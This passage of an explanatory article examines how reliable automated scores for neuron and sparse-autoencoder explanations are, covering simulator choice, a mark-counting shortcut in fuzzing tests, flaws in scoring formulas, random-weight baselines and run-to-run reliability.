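On the GPT-2 XL neurons, however, most of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 (0.027) came from telling excerpts apart. Jev had no detectable lead in rank correlation, which compares the order of the tokens by activation instead of the activations themselves, averaging 0.074 to GPT-4's 0.083. Jev could use the whole excerpt, while GPT-4 could use only the text up to each token, but this made little difference. When Chen hid the later text from Jev on 100 neurons, its score fell by only 0.002.

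The appendix reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.125 with OpenAI's original simulation method. This was below GPT-4's average, but Llama scored higher than GPT-4 on 182 of the 400 neurons, and Chen could not establish that GPT-4 was better by this measure. Llama was clearly worse than Jev. It averaged only 0.068 when it had to answer Jev's questions about one token at a time. Two small open models designed for that kind of question averaged 0.012 and 0.000, no better than with shuffled explanations.

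The same explanations therefore averaged anywhere from 0.00 to 0.20, depending on the simulator and how Chen used it.

The 400 neurons are 0.13 percent of the model's neurons, which is enough to estimate the average score with a standard error of 0.010. Their median GPT-4 score was 0.099. A random sample of this size should include only one or two neurons with a score of 0.8 or higher, so it provides almost no evidence about OpenAI's best explanations.

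At the prices Chen lists, re-scoring one explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL with Jev would now cost about $1,400, compared with about $74,000 at Neuronpedia's 2023 price.

Chen had also planned to test a current general-purpose language model as the simulator but did not do so, and nobody else appears to have published such a test for these neurons. It is still unclear how much higher GPT-4's explanations would score with one of the strongest models of 2026 as the simulator.

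### A shortcut that the scorer ignored

Chen found a larger shortcut in "fuzzing", a scoring method that takes less compute and is now common for sparse autoencoders. In fuzzing, a language model receives an explanation and an excerpt with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests for directions in GPT-2 small. For 500 of these directions, the software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in examples that activated the direction and 3.6 in examples that did not.

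A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the non-activating examples, was right 96.9 percent of the time, with both kinds of example weighted equally. The language models that read the explanations were right 83.8 percent of the time. Chen then rebuilt the examples so that the number and position of the marks no longer indicated the answer. The rule's accuracy fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001.

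Llama evidently had not used the shortcut. A scorer may not use a shortcut even when the test allows one, so the success of a simple rule is not evidence that the published scores are inflated. But it does mean that we need other evidence, such as a test with shuffled explanations, to know what the scores measure.

### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which Tuomas Oikarinen, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, tested the formulas used to compute such scores. The researchers mostly used units with known meanings, such as the output of an image classifier for one kind of object. They started with a correct list of the inputs that fit the unit's meaning and changed it in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they removed about half of the entries at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. In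 the extra-labels test, they added about as many wrong entries as there were correct ones, as if the explanation were too broad.

A useful score should fall in both cases, and the researchers required it to do so for more than 90 percent of units. Only five of the 18 measures they tried clearly passed, including ordinary correlation and the F1 score that Huang and colleagues used in their audit. The table shows how often some of the measures fell.

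| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's choice of correlation was therefore sound, but top-and-random scoring made correlation much worse at detecting explanations that are too broad. According to the paper, this is why the explanations in the 2023 audit had fairly low F1 scores even though OpenAI had scored them very highly.

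The extra labels were random, but a real explanation that is too broad is more likely to name a related category, such as "animals" for a unit that responds to dogs. When the researchers used real broader categories instead of random labels in an image classifier, top-and-random correlation fell for 70 percent of units and ordinary correlation fell for 99.6 percent.

The missing-labels test probably makes top-and-random scoring look better than it is for polysemantic neurons. The test removes labels at random, so many of the missing labels belong to top inputs, where their absence lowers the score. But an explanation that leaves out a real neuron's weaker meaning could score almost as high as a complete one, because that meaning may not appear in the top excerpts.

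Recall fails completely on extra labels, which is a problem for reading neurons by hand. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checking whether a description fits the top examples is the same as measuring recall. A description as broad as "English text" would pass that check for most neurons in GPT-2 XL.

The researchers also tested whether each measure scored correct pairings of units and explanations higher than incorrect ones. A perfect measure would get 1. Ordinary correlation got 0.88, top-and-random correlation 0.66 and top-and-random rank correlation 0.34. Most tokens barely activate a neuron, so their rank order depends mostly on tiny differences. Jev's lack of a lead in rank correlation is therefore weak evidence against its higher score.

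These experiments included GPT-2 XL, but they tested only the outputs that predict its most common tokens, not the MLP neurons that OpenAI explained. They also used known labels instead of a simulator's predictions. Their results are about the scoring formula and the choice of text, both of which apply to OpenAI's scores.

OpenAI could not easily have switched to ordinary correlation, because the method needs much more text. The language model tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* used 204,800 tokens, equal to 3,200 of OpenAI's excerpts. Scoring every neuron on that much text would have taken almost a billion GPT-4 requests instead of 3 million.

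### Models with random weights

A high score might also reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using EleutherAI's Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the trained models and versions with random weights, then compared fuzzing scores for 100 directions from each autoencoder.

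In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found earlier that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual representation in a trained model with random numbers, using new ones every time the token appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. If the scorer had mainly been counting marks, it should have done well on the control too.

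The likely explanation is that even a random network passes on information about which word it has received, so an autoencoder can find a direction for a single word. Examples from the random models include directions for "papers", "trainers" and "small", which are easy to explain. The average score did not show that directions in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly continued to respond to one or a few, however deep the layer.

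Many of OpenAI's best-explained neurons also respond to simple groups of words, such as days of the week. Their high scores show that the explanations predict activations, but not that the neurons do anything sophisticated. OpenAI's token lookup table helps identify such neurons.

The random-weights result may not carry over to single neurons. An autoencoder is trained to find directions that are seldom active, whereas a neuron in a random network takes a random weighted sum and would probably respond to a mixture of unrelated words. Heap and colleagues did not use simulation, which they considered too expensive. Running OpenAI's method on GPT-2 XL with random weights would be a direct test. If the neurons' scores still averaged close to 0.15, the original scores would be poor evidence of anything the model learned in training.

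### Changing the sample, the explainer or the wording

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues examined how much scores depend on choices unrelated to the unit being explained. They scored sparse autoencoder directions in Pythia-160M and in Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, then changed one part of the procedure at a time and scored each direction again.

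They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between directions. A value of 1 means that the scores stay the same when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means that a direction's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next. The estimate can fall slightly below 0. The results for their version of simulation scoring were:

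| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 |

In one case, five draws of examples led to nearly identical explanations of the same direction, but the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The ten highest-scoring directions in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

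The problem is probably smaller for OpenAI's scores than these numbers suggest. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the method as predicting each token, but the prompt they print calls for one number per text. If they scored the directions with that prompt, each correlation depends on a small set of numbers, compared with 640 in OpenAI's test. The average for Pythia-160M also varied from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. With more than 200 directions, luck in choosing examples should mostly cancel out, so something else may have changed between draws.

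OpenAI's procedure is also less random, because half of its excerpts come from the few that activate the neuron most. Still, each released score depends on one set of ten excerpts, so different excerpts could change which neurons score above 0.8, even if the average over all neurons stayed nearly the same.

The last row of the table shows that rewording an explanation without changing its meaning had little effect on which directions scored well. This suggests that GPT-4's exact phrasing did not matter much in 2023 either. But the same model wrote and scored the new wordings, so a different simulator might be more sensitive to them.

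Excerpt length also affects scores. When Chen tested Jev on the same occurrences of 43 sparse autoencoder directions in GPT-2 small, its average score was 0.084 higher with 17-token excerpts than with 64-token ones. A project that uses shorter excerpts than OpenAI did can therefore report higher scores even if its explanations are no better.
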